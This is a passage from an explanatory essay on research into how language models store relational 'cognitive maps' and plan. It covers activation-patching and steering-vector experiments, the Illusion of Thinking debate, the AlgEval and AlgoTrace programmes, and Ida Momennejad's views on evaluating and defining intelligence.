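This separation is clean enough that arithmetic on the activations can change the models' answers. Qin and colleagues put one name in two different roles and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they applied the difference to two people in another family, the models mostly answered as if those two had swapped places.

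Another experiment tested whether models work out everyone's position as they read or store separate links and join them later. Beth was Alice's daughter in one text and Alice's mother in the other. Both texts then made Carol Beth's daughter, so Carol was Alice's granddaughter in the first and her sister in the second. Qin and colleagues took the activations for the statement about Carol from the second text and put them into the first. Carol should then have become Alice's sister if the model had already worked out her place in the family, but remained Alice's granddaughter if it had stored only her link to Beth.

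The answers generally fitted the idea that links are stored separately. The exceptions were mostly in the family trees, where the answers shifted towards the relationship in the other text. In the six-room example, storing links separately lets a planner adapt when the doors change.

The links a model stores can contradict each other. Qin and colleagues edited a small part of what models had stored, and the models then named Beth as Alice's daughter but Daisy as Beth's mother.

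Storage of this kind would fit the pattern in CogEval, where models listed links well but planned long routes badly. A model only has to retrieve a link to list it, but to plan a four-step route it has to join four links while it answers and avoid many wrong turnings. This is an inference that Qin and colleagues did not test. Their main tasks had only three entities and two stated relations, so the models never had to choose between routes or find a way out of a cluster. They also did not test GPT-4.

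### Later models

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before their final answer. Qin and colleagues suggest that this gives a model more capacity for joining links. It may also change the map, because a model can use what it has written as well as the original prompt. Early reasoning models still failed on long problems. None of the studies that follow used the CogEval prompts, so they do not directly update the 2023 scores.

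Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help.

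In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests were at fault. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small, and the models got zero for not solving them. In Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move, and some stopped early, remarking on the length. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

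The complaint about the boat is decisive for those puzzles. The argument about length is weaker. Lawsen estimated that the limit allowed about 12 disks, but most models failed before 9. Lawsen also ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could recall. Length cannot explain the CogEval failures, because GPT-4 failed on four-step routes. A community graph takes fewer moves than Tower of Hanoi but offers more wrong choices at each one.

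*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) attributes the collapse on Tower of Hanoi to accumulated small errors. Leading models did well up to five or six disks, then their success rate dropped to zero. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent, and would almost never complete the million or so for twenty. A system built from language models made over a million moves without a mistake. As with MAP, the larger system completed a task that the models had failed on their own, even in far shorter versions.

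A gap between single steps and whole routes also appears in more recent models that work with images. *Planning with the Views* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed models pictures of real indoor scenes and asked what the camera would see after a series of moves, or which moves led from one view to another. The best models got about half of these questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. When they had to plan the moves themselves to locate a target view, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 21.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro 19.9%, even though they had a picture of the scene from above. Over 90% of the successes came only after the target was in sight. Judging camera angles is a different skill from reading a list of doors, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Training also narrowed the gap, with a much smaller model's success rate rising from 2.5% to 47.8% after it learned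 from a graph of the views it had passed through while exploring.

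## How does Momennejad think AI abilities should be judged?

Momennejad wants researchers to judge AI one ability at a time, over many trials, and then look inside the model for the method behind its answers. Psychologists have long tested abilities separately, and CogEval is based on that practice. Looking for methods inside models is newer, and has produced good evidence about single steps of reasoning but much less about whole algorithms.

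### One intelligence or many

When the host of a Microsoft Research podcast asked in March 2024 what general intelligence is, Momennejad began with g, psychologists' name for a general capacity to learn and reason that does not depend on what a person already knows. Critics have called the concept too Western, too individualistic and too focused on logic. Momennejad still found something useful in it, because people can apply the same way of reasoning to different subjects.

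Momennejad called the idea of a single system that could solve every possible problem after one course of training "a little bit untenable". Intelligence has evolved several times, in species with different problems to solve, so there is no single natural solution to copy. Momennejad also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no machine learning method is best at everything. Momennejad thinks it is better to break intelligence into components such as logic and planning, and build agents that combine them like Lego pieces to solve problems they have never encountered.

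The theorem is weaker support than it sounds because it averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure. One system could be good at all of those. Evolution doesn't settle the question either, since a single human brain can learn chess, law and cooking. But Momennejad limited the claim with the words "at least at this point", and did not object to calling an assistant general if that just means it has a broad toolbox.

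Some abilities may belong to groups, and testing one agent at a time would not reveal them. Momennejad and colleagues have studied people and reinforcement learning agents that combine elements to invent new ones, much as in the game Little Alchemy. Groups in which only some members communicated directly innovated better than groups in which everyone did.

### What counts as humanlike

In the podcast, Momennejad considered an AI system humanlike if it makes the kinds of mistakes people make and finds the same tasks easy or hard, whereas people often use the word to mean "as good as a human". For example, people tend to give extra weight to the first and last things they hear, and a humanlike system would too. GPT-4 failed at versions of Tower of Hanoi that people can solve, so it was not humanlike overall, though it could still be humanlike on particular tasks. People also learn from less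 data and use less energy than AI systems do. Momennejad doubted that anyone needs AI to be humanlike in everything.

Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, separates three goals that researchers tend to conflate: imitating behaviour, explaining how brains work, and solving engineering problems. Progress on one need not bring progress on the others. *Navigates Like Me* (2023), which Momennejad co-wrote, describes an agent that moved through a 3D video game naturally enough to pass a Turing test, in which people try to tell human behaviour from a machine's. Two other agents failed the test. The researchers suspected that how well people judged the agents depended more on fixed beliefs about AI than on familiarity with games. If so, the result of such a test depends partly on who judges it.

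*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains the gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps and representations it uses, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. A machine could reach humanlike judgements by steps that no human uses. According to The Transmitter's *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, Aran Nayebi thinks the test should close this gap by also requiring models to match the activity patterns of biological brains. CogEval is much less strict, because it treats planning as something a machine could do in its own way.

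### Measuring the right thing, repeatedly

Like Momennejad, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to start from a concept. In *Position*, they argue that evaluating generative AI is like measuring democracy or ideology in the social sciences. Their example is a chatbot's tendency to demean social groups. Evaluators first have to decide which groups and which kinds of remark they mean, and only then can they ask whether their annotators and scoring rules measure that. It would also help to separate the conceptual question of whether a cognitive map has to be usable for planning from the question of whether prompts about rooms and doors can detect one.

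Momennejad also wants models judged by the average of many answers rather than the first or the best. In the podcast, Momennejad recalled a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 might solve some problem only once in a hundred tries. Whether such a model "can" solve the problem depends on what you need it for, since that success rate is enough if you can easily check the answers but not if you have to act on the first one.

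### Machines programmed in plain language

Momennejad and colleagues concluded in the 2023 paper that their results were more consistent with a language model being a machine programmable in ordinary language than with it being an emergent intelligence comparable to that of people or animals. A detailed enough prompt can make a model execute an algorithm as a computer would. Some of the skill then comes from the prompt, and an evaluator has to work out how much. MAP, which has separate instructions for each role, is an extreme case.

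This view fits the models of 2023 better than it fits reasoning models, which write intermediate steps that nobody gave them. Reasoning models may have learned a general way to search for answers, or they may be following patterns from similar problems in their training data. We can't tell which from their scores alone.

### From behaviour to algorithms

In *Position* (2025), a different paper with the same short title, Eberle, McGee and colleagues, including Momennejad, want researchers to find out which algorithms language models learn and use. They call this programme AlgEval. Its basic unit is the algorithmic primitive, a minimal operation, such as finding the nearest neighbour, that a model can use to build a longer reasoning process. They compare the primitives to a vocabulary and the ways of combining them to a grammar.

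A researcher following AlgEval chooses a task with known algorithms, works out what traces each would leave inside the model, and looks for them. The researcher then alters or disables the suspected mechanism to see whether the behaviour changes. Eberle and colleagues ask, for example, why DeepSeek-R1 appears to backtrack when a line of thought fails. It may have acquired this behaviour through reinforcement learning or from worked mathematics solutions in its earlier training data.

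A case study used Meta's Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The prompt described a small tree of rooms, two steps deep, and the model had to answer yes or no about a path from the lobby to a goal. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it draws on some earlier words more than others, which researchers call attention. In the 8B model, the position where the answer appears gave significantly more attention to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and to rooms on the wrong path in three. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce only one or two such layers, so the model seems to have favoured the right route. Early and middle layers attended to links between pairs of rooms. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and the correct answer drew attention around layer 19.

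Eberle and colleagues then looked for breadth-first and depth-first search. In each layer they found the two rooms with the most similar activations and treated that pair as one step of a search. They compared the sequence of steps with every order in which either algorithm could have explored the tree. On average, 18% of steps matched breadth-first search in the right order and 24% matched depth-first search, even though matching steps did not have to be in adjacent layers. The 70B model gave similar results, with a clearer separation between right and wrong routes.

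They think the attention patterns suggest that current models do not build a full world model or search exhaustively. I accept only part of this.

The results count against these two textbook searches, provided that a model would take one step per layer and mark it by making two rooms' activations similar. A search organised differently would score just as low. A poor match with either search is also weak evidence about the world model, because someone who knows a town perfectly doesn't explore every street before walking to the station. And a tree two steps deep hardly requires a search. Qin and colleagues provide better evidence about what models store, because they changed activations and saw the answers change.

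### Adding a step to a model's reasoning

In *AlgoTrace* (2026), Lippl, McGee and colleagues, again including Momennejad, did intervene. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. They recorded activations from layer 17 of Microsoft's Phi-4 while it wrote out its reasoning, and sorted them into 50 clusters with a standard algorithm. To label a cluster, they showed GPT-4o 50 tokens from it, each with the 15 tokens on either side, and asked what role those 50 tokens played. One cluster appeared where Phi-4 was choosing the nearest city, and another where it was checking its work.

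For each cluster they averaged the output of 35 attention heads, the components that direct attention. This gave a vector v, a list of numbers that might stand for the operation. They then added it to the activations while Phi-4 worked on a tour:

h̃ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h̃ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the change. If v represents the operation, Phi-4 should perform it more when α is positive and less when α is negative.

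The nearest-neighbour vector raised the proportion of nearest-neighbour paths by 56.1% over the baseline, and a vector for generating paths raised the number of unique valid paths by 143.9%. Both figures are the largest effects across six layers and all the positive strengths tested. The vectors weren't perfectly selective, since the nearest-neighbour one also raised the number of unique paths by 72%. The figures measure control over Phi-4's method, not its skill. More nearest-neighbour paths need not mean better tours, because always going to the closest city can leave a long trip at the end.

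Lippl and colleagues got a cleaner result with two vectors they extracted from a much simpler task, naming the first or last node of a path. When they added the first-node vector in the middle of Phi-4's work on a tour, the model mentioned the first city significantly more often. The last-node vector did the same for the last city, and neither vector had a detectable effect on mentions of the other city.

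Combining operations was less reliable. Lippl and colleagues gave models two paths and asked which of the end nodes had the higher reward. Llama-3-8B could do this only after seeing worked examples. The researchers then added a vector for finding the end of a path to a vector for comparing rewards. With the combined vector, Llama-3-8B did nearly as well without examples as it had with them. The same method worked in only some of the other models, so it is not a general account of how language models combine steps.

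The clusters also showed that Phi-4's answers to the travelling salesperson problem fell into two groups, a split that an average score would hide. In one group it searched by brute force, and in the other it made a random guess and stopped. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training in reasoning, worked more uniformly and spent more of its text checking and planning its answer.

Lippl and colleagues disclose a financial conflict of interest. Momennejad's employer developed the Phi models, and Lippl and McGee were interns there. The conflict matters most for the comparison between the two Phi models, which favors the newer one, and less for the method, which the researchers also tried on Llama and Qwen models from other companies.

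### Should researchers start with a hypothesis?

Many researchers who try to reverse-engineer language models prefer to start with the model and see what they find. If you look only for algorithms you already know, you may miss the one the model uses. Eberle and colleagues themselves cite networks that do clock arithmetic (in which 9 plus 5 is 2) by placing numbers around a circle and applying trigonometry. Someone checking only for the method taught in schools would have missed this. The Llama case study has the same problem, as it shows more about what the models were not doing than about what they were doing.

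Eberle and colleagues reply that nobody looks at data without assumptions, so it is better to state hypotheses openly and combine them with exploration. *AlgoTrace* is a good example, and there the exploration came first. One cluster was active mainly on the total distance of a finished tour, which suggested that it just recorded the total. But Lippl and colleagues noticed that checks and comparisons often followed, and guessed that the cluster also prompted them. To test this, they added the cluster's vector, and the number of words to do with verification rose by as much as 655%.

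Eberle and colleagues were also sceptical about using AI to explain AI, because they thought designing rigorous tests probably required better reasoning than models had in 2025. They allowed that models could help with routine work, and in *AlgoTrace* GPT-4o's labels were highly consistent with those the researchers wrote by hand.

### Scale and its costs

Momennejad and colleagues suggested in 2023 that scale might have been a costly, carbon-heavy shortcut to skills that smaller, better designed models could also acquire. Brains learn with far less energy and data, so such learning is possible, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to build a machine that does it. Eberle and colleagues say that one interaction with a language model, which they specify as GPT-3 on hard problems, can emit as much carbon as five gallons of petrol. That can't be right for an ordinary exchange, because burning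 five gallons of petrol releases about 44 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly what an American power grid emits in generating 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

The harder challenge for Momennejad is that language models have acquired many of these skills without much obvious help from neuroscience. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) called for investment in brain-inspired research to speed up AI progress. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which artificial animals must handle the physical world as skilfully as real ones. Language models have improved greatly since then by other methods.

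That route did not depend only on bigger computers. Eberle and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the training cost, using reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. This supports Momennejad's view that scale is not all that matters, but it does not show that copying the brain is the way to cut costs. AlgEval has not yet produced the promised savings. Lippl and colleagues propose training models to predict the next primitive instead of the next word, but leave this to future work.

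### Deployment and bias

Momennejad's papers on language models discuss safety mainly in terms of knowing where a model will fail. The 2023 paper advised caution in applying language models to problems involving planning or complex structures. Its scores are too old to show which current models need that caution, but anyone considering deploying one could run the same kind of test on it.

Lippl and colleagues hope to predict failures from a model's primitives, so that people can avoid using it where it is likely to go wrong. Such predictions would be more useful than a list of past mistakes, because they could cover situations nobody has tested. Their experiments show that they can push a model towards a particular step, but not that they can predict when it will get a problem wrong.

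They also suggest tracing harmful biases to particular primitives and correcting those through further training. Eberle and colleagues add that a bias could arise in a single primitive, in a combination of primitives, or in a whole algorithm. They expect that understanding all three better will help engineers comply with safety standards. The tasks in *AlgoTrace* were routes, logic puzzles and mathematics problems, so its use against social bias remains a proposal.
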